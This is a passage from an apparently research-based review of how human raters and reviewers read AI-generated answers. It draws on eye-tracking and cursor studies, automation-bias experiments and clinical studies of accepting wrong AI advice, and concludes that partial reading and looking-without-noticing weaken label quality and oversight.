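Raters often skim or skip the last part of an answer, and they skip more of the answer they reject. The most direct evidence comes from de Langis and colleagues, who recorded how crowdworkers read while comparing answers. Three other teams tracked people's eyes, in one case together with the cursor, as they read and judged AI-written text. These four studies are much closer to a rater's job than experiments with snacks or gambles, but the researchers mainly wanted to study preferences, not whether people checked the answers.

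### Unread endings

To build the PreferRead dataset, De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of helpfulness preferences. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, and three of them judged each pair. The page blurred everything except the text around the cursor. Items averaged 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and about 136 in each answer. Workers received $3 for a tutorial and ten items, which gave them some reason to hurry.

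A word counted as covered if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, workers covered 59% of the words in prompts and 55% in answers. Careful readers also skip many short words, so workers did not necessarily ignore almost half of each answer. But nobody measured how many words people cover in this interface when they are known to have read a whole text, so it is hard to say how far 55% falls short of a full reading.

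The position of the skipped words is more informative. Workers seldom skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. Words like "the" are about as common at the end as at the beginning, so ordinary word-skipping can't easily explain the rise. Some workers may have seen the later words but moved the cursor over them too quickly to reach 160 milliseconds, though they were still reading the end less closely than the beginning. In the rice answer, the false sentence runs from the 33rd word to the 50th of 57, where a rater is more likely to be skimming or to have stopped reading.

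On average, workers skipped 21.7 words of the rejected answer and 15.6 words of the chosen one. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because rejected answers in the dataset were slightly shorter (130 words against 142). The skipped-word counts must use a stricter definition of skipping than the coverage figures, which imply about 61 skipped words in a 136-word answer (45%). They may include only words the cursor never touched.

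De Langis and colleagues suspect that raters recognise the worse answer early and see no need to finish it. That would often be sensible, for example when the first line shows that the answer is based on a misreading of the question. But the same pattern would appear if some raters rejected an answer because they had stopped reading before its best part. Observing how people read can't distinguish between these explanations.

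An auditor should probably worry more about text that raters skipped in the chosen answer than in the rejected one, because training on the rater's choice rewards the whole chosen answer, including the parts the rater didn't read.

Response times alone would not have revealed most of this. Workers averaged 315 to 338 milliseconds per word on the answers, depending on whether they agreed with each other. That is roughly 180 to 190 words a minute, within the usual range for someone who reads everything. They may have read the beginning slowly, because they had to move the spotlight, and hurried through the rest.

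### Going back to an answer

Workers re-read at least one section (the prompt or either answer) in 54% of comparisons. They went back to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. The researchers counted a section as re-read if a worker left it for another section and later returned, and they ignored visits shorter than a second to exclude stray cursor movements.

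Among workers who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. This may have been a final check before submitting, as de Langis and colleagues interpret it, but the evidence for that is weak, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people looked mostly at the image they were about to choose.

Workers went back to the prompt in 26.1% of cases, about as often as they went back to the rejected answer, though De Langis and colleagues describe returns to the prompt as rare. These returns could be useful, because a rater may need to look at the request again to check whether an answer did what the user asked.

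In some comparisons, workers apparently never spent a full second on one of the three sections. Visiting all three takes at least two moves between sections, or at least three if the worker also goes back to one. If every worker had visited all three, the average would have been at least 0.46 × 2 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.54 moves, but it was 2.47. If the researchers counted moves and returns by the same rules, workers must have skipped a section in at least a few percent of comparisons. The data already excluded the 1.9% of comparisons in which workers covered less than a tenth of the words, some of which may have been accidental clicks.

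Most workers re-read in some of their ten comparisons but not in others, so a developer couldn't safely judge a rater's habits from one or two items. The researchers found no relation between re-reading and how similar the two answers were in meaning, though one might expect people to go back more often when the answers are similar.

### Agreement between raters

Most of the answer pairs had no known right choice, so de Langis and colleagues compared pairs of workers who chose the same answer with pairs who chose different ones.

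| Average | Workers who agreed | Workers who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Word coverage | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The differences in moves and reading time were statistically significant. The difference in coverage was not, and the difference in word overlap narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Re-reading was more common among workers who agreed, while looping (going back and forth between the two answers) was more common among those who disagreed.

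The last two results seem to conflict, because anyone who loops is also re-reading. It may be that a single return often confirms a choice, while repeated returns mean the choice is difficult. A hard pair could cause slow reading, looping and disagreement even when raters are careful. The associations are also small. With about 2,940 comparisons, the chi-square of 11.25 for re-reading corresponds to a correlation of √(11.25 ÷ 2,940), or about 0.06.

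De Langis and colleagues conclude from the coverage result that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality. This follows only if agreement is a good measure of quality, but raters who use the same shortcut can agree perfectly.

Suppose three raters compare the rice answer with a duller but correct one. If all three stop after the third sentence and choose the rice answer, all three pairs of raters agree. If one of them reads on, notices the false claim and chooses the other answer, that rater's label is better, but only one of the three pairs still agrees.

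An average over 1,000 pairs could also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If the ending changes the verdict in only 20 pairs, careful reading will barely affect overall agreement. Agreement in this study was low, at 0.25 after correction for chance, and the workers' choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement was probably a matter of taste, which more careful reading would not remove.

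### Webcams and cursors on visible text

Uncovering text with a cursor can change how people read, so records from pages where everything is visible are useful. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected such records from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers picked topics that interested them and asked AI models at least three questions about each. For some topics they scored one answer at a time, and for others they compared two answers side by side. Software estimated their gaze from a webcam and logged gaze and cursor positions about ten times a second. The dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 questions from 59 workers.

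Workers had to reach at least 70% accuracy in a calibration test. They also had to keep a minimum share of their gaze on the answers and view a minimum share of the characters. Of 83 workers, 39 missed one or both of these minimums. The researchers then checked the summaries workers wrote of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal.

The dataset can't be used to estimate how many raters barely read, because the researchers deliberately removed some of the raters most likely to have done so. The 39 workers who fell below a minimum don't provide an estimate either, because an inaccurate webcam can place someone's gaze outside a text box while she is reading it. Even after the removals, one of the typical reading patterns was to hardly read the answer at all.

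On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They read short answers quickly and then went back over them, but with longer answers they lingered near the beginning and moved forward slowly. This supports the finding from blurred text that raters concentrate on the beginning, though individual reading paths varied greatly.

The webcam data are less convincing about exactly where people looked. Attention seemed to centre on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the lines below in the left-hand answer. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the page layout. But the opening words of the right-hand answer and the line ends of the left-hand answer are both near the middle of the screen, so a webcam tracker that tends to place gaze too close to the middle could produce much of the same pattern.

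Cursor and gaze positions were strongly correlated for medium and long answers, because people had to put the mouse over the text box to scroll, but only weakly correlated for short ones. Like scroll records, cursor position is therefore more useful for long answers than for short ones. Some of the correlation may be mechanical, though, since scrolling brings later text under a stationary cursor.

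### Predicting preferences from these records

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer in 695 comparisons.

| What the program used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Selected measures, without the cursor | 61% |
| Selected measures, without gaze | 63% |
| Selected measures, with both | 64% |

The selected measures included text length, gaze records and cursor records. Adding gaze records to cursor records made almost no difference overall, though the program relied more on gaze when answers were short.

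The 64% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the program. When the program used every measure, it was right 61% of the time, a gain of six percentage points over the text alone instead of nine.

One useful measure was how far into an answer the person had read. People were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read more of it, which fits the spotlight study, where people skipped more of the answers they rejected. People may finish answers because they already like them, or reading to the end may make them prefer an answer, and either could happen without their checking a claim.

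These workers also had little chance to show they could catch mistakes. They were asking about unfamiliar topics, and the researchers had picked widely used models whose answers usually contained no obvious errors. In a later test, the researchers asked workers to judge the accuracy of a small model's answers. They told these workers to search the internet, because even that model's errors were hard to spot at first glance.

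### Eye trackers in the laboratory

In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 participants with a laboratory eye tracker that took 60 samples a second. All participants had at least a master's degree. Each evaluated answers to 30 prompts and could skip up to 15 others if they felt unqualified to judge the answers, an option paid raters may not have. For each prompt, they read and rated the two answers one at a time, then chose the one they preferred. The answers averaged 58 words.

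Participants never fixated on about 51% of the words in an answer. That is similar to the 45% of words that fell below the minimum in the spotlight study, though cursor and eye-tracking figures aren't directly comparable. People skip some words in ordinary reading, which could account for much of the 51%. The researchers did not report whether participants skipped more words near the end, so the figure doesn't show that they left answers unfinished.

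One of the corrections to the eye-tracking data could have hidden some skimming. If a fixation appeared on a different line from the previous one and further to the right, the software treated this as tracker drift and moved the fixation back to the previous line. The rule works for someone reading line by line, but if a participant glanced diagonally down the page, the software could record her as reading along a single line.

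Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also report that people spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Volunteers in an earlier project had assigned the "preferred" and "rejected" labels, and the participants' own choices matched them only 58% of the time. The finding is therefore about answers that other people had rejected, many of which the participants preferred.

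Participants may have spent longer per word on the rejected answers partly because of the text itself. The preferred answers were longer, and people may have moved faster through longer texts. The researchers also ran the answers through a model that predicts reading times from text alone. It also predicted longer times per word for the rejected answers, although the difference was smaller and disappeared among pairs on which participants had agreed unanimously. Because the model had no access to anyone's judgment, at least some of the effect may come from the text.

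In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 38 students, none of them native English speakers. Each student read 15 pairs of texts averaging 65 words, one text after the other, and then rated which was better while both were on the screen. The students were not asked comprehension questions. The researchers discarded 83 readings of pairs, including some with unusually short or long reading times, and kept 487. They named their dataset GREAT.

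The students spent about 21 seconds on each text, a pace of roughly 180 words a minute, so most had time to read everything. Their preferences matched existing labels for the same texts 80% of the time, far more often than in the other laboratory study, which suggests the better text was often fairly obvious.

He and colleagues found that texts with better labels received more gaze time per unit of screen area and more backward eye movements, but less total fixation time. The researchers had predicted less gaze time per unit of area for better texts, the opposite of what they found, yet they describe the result as support for their prediction. Together the three gaze measures explained about 10% of the variation in the labels, which came from the original judges and not from the students whose eyes the researchers tracked.

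In a separate test, the researchers predicted the students' own choices, using only the roughly 30% of readings in which students had expressed a strong preference. Adding gaze data raised accuracy from 60.1% to 63.9%. If that subset contained about 146 pairs, the improvement is five or six more correct predictions. This is too small to support decisions about individual raters, even if the aim were only to predict their preferences.

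### Gaze predicted from the text

Some research on gaze and preference labels involves no tracking of raters. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) proposed GazeReward, a method that uses models trained on older eye-tracking data to predict how long a typical reader would look at each word of an answer. They gave these predictions to a reward model along with the text. The best version raised the reward model's accuracy from 65.9% to 70.2% in one test and from 54.7% to 62.3% in another.

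Predicted gaze may be useful for training reward models, but it can't show whether a particular rater read anything. It depends only on the text, so the rice answer would get the same values whether Anna stopped after three sentences or David read all five. An auditor who sees a claim that gaze data improved a reward model should check whether the data was measured with eye tracking or predicted.

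### How far the evidence goes

| Study | Instrument | People | Material | Main finding about reading | Tested whether people caught a known error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues (PreferRead) | Blurred text uncovered with the cursor | 300 online workers | 1,000 pairs, about 136 words per answer | More skipping toward the end, especially in rejected answers | No |
| Chang and colleagues (IFLLM) | Webcam and cursor | 59 online workers, after removals | 1,336 questions, with one or two answers each | More attention to the early part of answers | No |
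| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues (OASST-ETC) | Laboratory eye tracker | 24 graduates | 360 pairs, about 58 words per answer | About 51% of words never fixated | No |
| He and colleagues (GREAT) | Laboratory eye tracker | 38 students | 39 texts of about 65 words, read in pairs | Gaze weakly related to quality labels | No |

The evidence that raters read only part of an answer comes mainly from the first two studies. Both found that people concentrated on the beginning of an answer, even though the studies used different instruments with different weaknesses. The laboratory studies don't confirm or contradict this, because their texts were short and the researchers didn't report how reading changed from beginning to end.

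We know less about how common partial reading is in ordinary labelling. Three of the four teams discarded some of the people or readings that showed the least sign of reading, which would make raters look more thorough than they are. Participants also knew that researchers were recording them. But moving a spotlight over 356 words is tiring, and some workers might have read the same answers to the end on a normal page. Of the 20 people who commented on the spotlight in the researchers' pilot study, seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because they felt it helped them focus.

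These studies also don't show how much harm partial reading does. Skipping a polite closing sentence is harmless, but a rater who misses the sentence about rice left on the counter may approve dangerous advice. To measure the harm, researchers would have to put the same error near the beginning of an answer for some raters and near the end for others, then compare how often that answer wins. If it won more often with the error at the end, and reading records showed that the extra votes came from raters who hadn't reached the error, that would be good evidence that unread endings distort the labels.

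## Can a reviewer look at the decisive evidence and still miss the error?

A rater can reach the error in an answer and still miss it. In one laboratory study, people had to click on gauges to check an automated diagnosis. Some opened every gauge they needed and accepted a wrong diagnosis anyway.

### Automation bias

A commission error occurs when a person follows an automated recommendation that is wrong. Such errors are one result of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking or against contrary evidence. Mosier and Skitka introduced the idea in 1996, arguing that people may use a machine's output instead of seeking out information themselves. With Burdick, they later described two ways this leads to commission errors. A person may not look for other information, or may find it and discount it because it conflicts with the machine's advice.

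Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and judged that training and instructions do not prevent it. A record of what people looked at would be enough to detect the problem if it were only a failure to look.

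### Checking a diagnosis by opening gauges

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on, and the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Most students had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis. They could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

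The number of clicks doesn't show whether a check was adequate, because many readings have nothing to do with a given fault. Manzey and colleagues therefore analysed each fault in advance and listed the readings that someone would need to confirm or reject the diagnosis with certainty. They then calculated what we can call a necessary-information score:

necessary readings opened before ordering a repair ÷ all necessary readings for that fault

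The simplest faults required two readings, and harder ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two adjustments to the system, and the adjustments also counted toward the score. If a fault requires four readings and a student opens three of them along with five others, her score is 75%, even though opening eight readings looks thorough.

Word coverage can be high even when a rater skips necessary information, a weakness that the necessary-information score avoids. A rater who reads all of the rice answer except the fourth sentence covers 39 of its 57 words, or 68%. If the fourth sentence is the only necessary passage, her necessary-information score is zero.

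### Complete checks that failed

The first experiment had 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 each used one of three aids, which differed in how much they did after displaying the diagnosis. One left the repair to the student, another also listed the steps, and the third carried out the steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told the students with aids that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

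While the aid was right, students' scores averaged 93.5% and didn't fall significantly over time. The students did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which seems a sensible way to save effort. Scores were lower for the hardest faults (91.1%, against 97.6% for the simplest), mainly because students with the most automated aid tended to leave out the adjustments. Anyone reading the click records would have concluded that the students were checking the aid properly.

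But when the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who had it followed it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misidentified the same fault, so the fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose. Of the 18 who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The scores of students who caught the error and those who missed it did not differ significantly.

Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. Before the aid failed, the two groups had spent equal time per reading, so their earlier speed could not have predicted who would miss the error.

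The students probably took the extra time because they had noticed that a reading didn't fit the diagnosis and stopped to work out why. If so, making everyone keep each gauge open for longer wouldn't necessarily help.

The time per reading also doesn't show what went wrong for the others. They might not have taken in the readings, or they might have noticed the conflict and quickly decided to trust the aid. Manzey and colleagues thought the first explanation was more likely, but they considered the evidence inconclusive and ran a second experiment.

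### Asking people what they had seen

In the second experiment, 88 students used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and she filled in a questionnaire. It asked which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings she had opened, and how the critical readings related to each other. By comparing her answers with the click record, the researchers could separate three causes of a missed error. Eleven students followed the wrong advice:

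| Cause | Click record | Questionnaire | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looked at | At least one necessary reading unopened | Not needed for this classification | 6 |
| Looked at but not noticed | All necessary readings opened | Student could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Noticed but discounted | All necessary readings opened | Student reported the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had actually been much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two of the readings were related. The one student who had noticed the contradiction gave no clear reason for ignoring it.

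Four out of five is 80%, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. The experiment shows that people can miss a contradiction after opening all the evidence for it, but it is too small to tell us much about how often they do.

The classification can also hide some cases where a student failed to notice what she saw. A student who opened three of the four necessary readings counts as not having looked, even if one of the three plainly contradicted the diagnosis and she missed the contradiction.

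Recall is an imperfect measure of noticing, too. A student could see that the flow was low, decide it didn't matter, and a moment later remember it as normal because the diagnosis she had accepted implied normal flow. Giving the questionnaire immediately makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

On the questionnaire, 4 of the 77 students who correctly rejected the diagnosis also could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Failed recall was about 15 times as common among those who erred after a complete check (80% against 5%). But because far more students were right than wrong, half of the eight people in these two groups who failed the recall test had reached the right verdict. A failed recall test would be a good reason to recheck a reviewer's decision, but not to assume it was wrong.

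Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey described the same experiment at a conference in 2010, in *Misuse of automation*. They add that in their group's earlier studies, up to half of the people who made a commission error had opened all the information they needed. The pattern has therefore appeared more than once, but only in one laboratory and with essentially the same simulated task.

The second experiment also gives some reason to be less pessimistic about training. The aid gave 44 students a wrong diagnosis at both the start and the end of the session, and gave the other 44 a wrong one only at the end. Two students in the first group followed the wrong advice at the end, compared with nine in the second. All the students had been warned that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail seems to have made them less likely to follow wrong advice than the warning alone did.

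In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly. Their necessary-information score averaged 97.4%, against 92.0% for the others, and it stayed high even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. But these students worked for only about two hours, and nobody knows whether the effect would last for months.

### Missed nodules

Kundel and colleagues sorted missed lung nodules in a similar way, using gaze instead of clicks. A missed nodule was a search error if the radiologist never looked at it, a recognition error if they looked at it briefly, and a decision error if they looked at it for a long time. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, a look counted if it came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule.

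These categories correspond roughly to the three causes in the gauge experiment, but the proportions are very different. Decision errors accounted for 45% of the missed nodules, while only one of the 11 students clearly noticed the contradiction and dismissed it. This may be partly because a nodule can look like harmless tissue, so a radiologist might examine it carefully and reject it for a good reason, whereas the gauges flatly contradicted the aid.

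The methods also differ. A long dwell time suggests that the spot held the radiologist's attention, but it doesn't establish that she consciously considered a nodule and ruled it out. The questionnaire comes closer to showing this because people report what they saw. If the researchers had sorted the students by dwell time alone, they might have classified some who looked without noticing as having made a decision error.

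The proportions of search, recognition and decision errors also change with the material. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, decision errors were relatively uncommon in a study of lung CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of images. In virtual tours of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. Even within one type of breast scan, readers who missed masses had mostly looked at them, while misses of tiny calcium deposits were evenly split between search and recognition errors. An auditor therefore can't assume that the figures for chest X-rays apply to people reading text.

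Radiologists seem rarely to find a nodule without looking at or near it. In a CT study described by the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, 990 of 992 correctly detected nodules lay within 50 pixels of the radiologist's gaze. This may partly be because a radiologist who glimpses a nodule from the corner of her eye will usually look directly at it before reporting it. Of the nodules within the area they searched, the least successful radiologist recognised 47% and the most successful 83%. From a record of gaze, one could have identified the nodules that a radiologist had little chance of finding, but not which of the others she had found.

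### The gorilla in the scan

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and spread over five images in the stack. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

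Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. Wu and Wolfe put the average time spent looking at the gorilla at 329 milliseconds, and conclude that most of the misses were recognition errors. Twelve of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it, but the other eight may have missed it because they never did.

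To detect the failure, the researchers had to combine eye tracking with three increasingly specific questions about what the radiologists had seen. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that the published account doesn't specify which answers counted as noticing. This matters because people often say no when asked whether they saw anything unusual, but yes when asked about a particular object. In a surgical study that the review describes, only 4 of 32 participants reported anything unusual, but 13 reported at least one of two out-of-place things when asked about them specifically.

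Later studies also found that medical staff miss conspicuous things. An online survey showed anaesthetists and trainees a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head in it, and only 34 of 699 mentioned it. In a more realistic test, 33 of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a large breast mass. But the survey did not track eye movements, so it can't confirm that people looked at the gorilla without seeing it. It also counted people as noticing the gorilla only if they mentioned it in their comments, and some may have seen it without mentioning it.

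A study of nursing students more closely resembles the gauge experiments. In a simulation of a patient going into shock, 26 of 40 students looked at the relevant vital signs for at least 200 milliseconds but failed to deal with the problem. Hults and colleagues treat this as a failure to notice, but a student might also have read the numbers correctly without knowing what they meant or what to do.

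It is unclear whether experience helps. Hults and colleagues found that most studies were too small to show whether it does. In one study, 83% of medical students but only 42% of anaesthetists noticed a patient's head moving during an operation, perhaps because the anaesthetists were more selective about what they watched. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* argues that expertise can sometimes increase inattentional blindness.

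The gauge experiments are more relevant to reviewing AI outputs than the gorilla study. The radiologists were looking for nodules, and gorillas don't occur in lungs, so missing one isn't a failure at the assigned task. The students in the simulation were supposed to be checking the diagnosis, and they failed to take in the readings that would have shown it was wrong. Hults and colleagues warn that finding expected problems and noticing unexpected ones may depend on different mechanisms. A red-team reviewer looking for a leaked password might therefore be good at finding it and still miss a strange command that nobody told her to expect.

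### When the area of interest is too large

A flight-simulator study shows how easily researchers can overstate a case of looking without noticing. Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data* examined 28 simulated flights in which another aircraft moved into the crew's path. In 13, neither pilot commented on the conflict on the navigation display. At least one pilot was looking at that display for about 27% of the time that a conflict existed, and the average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds. Dill and Young conclude that many of the crews looked at the information without seeing the danger.

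But the researchers recorded only whether pilots looked at the display, not whether they looked at the symbol for the other aircraft. The researchers acknowledge that the pilots may have been concentrating on another part of the display. They also judged whether crews had noticed the aircraft by what the crews said aloud, so pilots who said nothing might have seen it and assumed it was a normal part of the simulation. That explanation fits the large differences between scenarios. Almost every crew spoke up about one kind of conflict, and almost none about another.

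The same mistake would be easy to make with text. Four minutes spent on a transcript doesn't show that a reviewer looked at the command that mattered. To claim that she looked at it and missed the error, an auditor needs evidence that she looked at that passage and separate evidence of what she took from it.

### Errors that readers don't see

Readers can also look directly at an error in a sentence without noticing it. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, gave people sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication". The verb should be "is", but the plural "magazines" just before it helps disguise the mistake. After each of these sentences disappeared, the researchers asked whether anything had been wrong with it. They asked ordinary comprehension questions after other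 sentences, so people mostly read for meaning.

In the first experiment, 77 students rejected only 21.7% of the faulty sentences. They also rejected 8.5% of the correct versions, so they may have rejected some of the faulty sentences for reasons other than the error. They answered 92% of the comprehension questions correctly, so they weren't simply careless.

Students spent about 750 milliseconds longer on faulty sentences they rejected than on faulty sentences they accepted. Their total reading time for the accepted ones was almost the same as for correct sentences. They did spend roughly 20 milliseconds longer around the verb, but Staub and colleagues found that this delay was no longer than expected, given that the verb was less predictable there. In earlier work, the same team found a similar pattern with repeated, missing and swapped words.

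This closely matches the time per reading in the gauge experiment, where people also slowed down when they noticed something wrong and otherwise kept their usual pace. However, slower readers were somewhat better at catching errors in general (a correlation of 0.32), whereas the students checking gauges had shown no difference in speed before the aid failed. That correlation explains only about 10% of the variation between readers, so overall reading speed would still be a poor way to identify those who miss errors.

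Expectations also affect what people notice. In a second experiment, the researchers mixed in more obvious grammatical mistakes, and a new group of students rejected 35.5% of the same faulty sentences. The increase is consistent with the benefit of seeing the automated aid fail, since in both cases people who had recently encountered an error were better at catching the next one.

In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) used material closer to a reviewer's work than sentences with grammatical slips. They gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports, with three minutes to read each one and describe any abnormalities. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong. For 44 physicians, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) detected it. For the other 46, it was a normal eye examination result in the middle of a description of bones, and only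 10 (22%) detected it.

The comparison suggests that a misplaced sentence is easier to miss when it sounds like the text around it. The false sentence in the rice answer is also written in the same tone as the good advice on either side. But the instructions may partly explain the difference in detection. A normal eye examination isn't an abnormality, so a physician could notice the sentence and see no reason to mention it. Kates and colleagues also didn't track eye movements, so they couldn't tell whether the physicians who missed the sentence had skipped it, read it without registering that it was out of place, or noticed it and said nothing.

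### What changes when the evidence is a passage of text

The simulated life-support system made scrutiny unusually easy to measure, because the clicks showed what each student had opened. An ordinary page of text leaves no such record, and even an auditor with gaze data can't simply copy the 2.8-degree rule for lung nodules. At a distance of 60 centimetres, 2.8 degrees covers 29 millimetres, or almost five lines of text. Under that rule, looking at the first line of the rice answer would usually count as looking at the fourth sentence, though nobody could read the fourth sentence while looking at the first line.

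Deciding which information is necessary is also harder with AI outputs. A life-support fault has a known cause and a short list of readings that identify it, but an answer to a medical or legal question may be wrong because of what it leaves out, so there is no faulty passage to look at. Even when the error is in one sentence, different raters need different evidence to recognise it. A rater who knows nothing about rice would have to read the sentence and look up the claim, while David only has to read it because he already knows the claim is false. Requiring every rater to open a source would lower David's score even though he didn't need one.

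Manzey and colleagues also trained their students for hours and made sure they could identify the faults. This largely removes Carla's problem, which is that she understands the false sentence but doesn't know it's false. In ordinary labelling, her gaze would show that she had reached the sentence, and on the questionnaire she could correctly report that the answer says reheating makes the rice safe. By the experiment's rules, she would count as having noticed the problem and discounted it, when she never knew there was one. Reading times wouldn't help much, because Carla has no reason to slow down at a claim she believes.

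An auditor could tell these cases apart by hiding the answer after the rater gives a verdict and asking two questions. The first is what the answer said about rice left out overnight. Ben would probably get this wrong, because he mistook the sentence for a repetition of the one before. The second is whether that advice is correct. Carla would say yes and David would say no. The auditor still wouldn't learn whether David gave the error any weight, and if the questions followed every answer, raters would soon learn to read with them in mind.

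## Do people look harder when an AI's advice is wrong?

In the gauge experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. People who judge an AI's advice often look harder when it is wrong too, but this doesn't reliably stop them from following it. Physicians in one study rejected most of the dangerous advice. In another, clinicians compared the AI's advice with an X-ray more often when the advice was wrong, but still accepted nearly half of the wrong advice.

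### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested physicians in a simulated hospital ward. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, along with four kinds of explanation, and the physician could change the prescription. The researchers had made up all the recommendations, and each physician saw four that were safe and two that were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

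Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 physicians. On average, the physicians made 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 704 they made when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute this increase almost entirely to the recommendation itself. Physicians averaged 94 fixations on the explanations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study had too few participants to show whether that difference was real.

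Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked all 38 participants whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to start automatically. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, since that would probably also have led to the treatment being stopped.

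Attention rose and most of the verdicts were right, but the extra attention may not be why they were right. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so an extreme recommendation could have looked wrong as soon as they read it. They may have kept looking at the screen because they had noticed the problem. To find out whether there was a good reason for the recommendation, they would have needed to go back to the patient's chart or vital signs, which they did not look at significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

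The number of fixations also had no strong link with how far the AI influenced a prescription, which the researchers measured as:

(final dose − initial dose) ÷ (recommended dose − initial dose)

A physician who first chose 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 200 would score 0.25. Nineteen people are too few to rule out a moderate link. The experiment also produced few failures to study. Physicians let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and only half of the physicians had usable gaze data, so perhaps six or seven of those failures have a record of where the physician looked.

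The gaze data come mostly from junior physicians. Based on Festor and colleagues' percentages, 6 of the 19 physicians with usable data were senior, compared with about 15 of the 19 without. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse argued for the AI's advice. If the fixation counts include that conversation, part of the increase may be due to the scene lasting longer rather than to closer scrutiny.

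Physicians' ratings of the explanations did not match how much they had looked at them, which is another reason to be wary of self-reports. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4 out of 4, to a display of the past cases that had most influenced the AI. Yet they looked at that display more, relative to its size, than at any other explanation, perhaps because it contained a lot of text and took longer to read.

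### Checking advice against an X-ray

In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested more people on a task with the evidence always on screen. Fifty-six medical students and physicians judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI recommendation appeared beside each image and was wrong in six cases. Half of the participants could also click a button to open a card explaining where on the image to look and what signs to look for.

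Both groups looked harder when the advice was wrong. In the study's statistical model, people without the button spent about 31% longer on the X-ray than when the advice was right. They also switched between looking at the X-ray and the advice more often. The button increased both measures. When the advice was wrong, people with the button switched 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for people without it, and looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds instead of 4.3.

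People with the button rejected 56.5% of the wrong recommendations (95 of 168), and people without it rejected 51.2% (86 of 168). The difference is only about one standard error, and someone guessing at random would have rejected about half.

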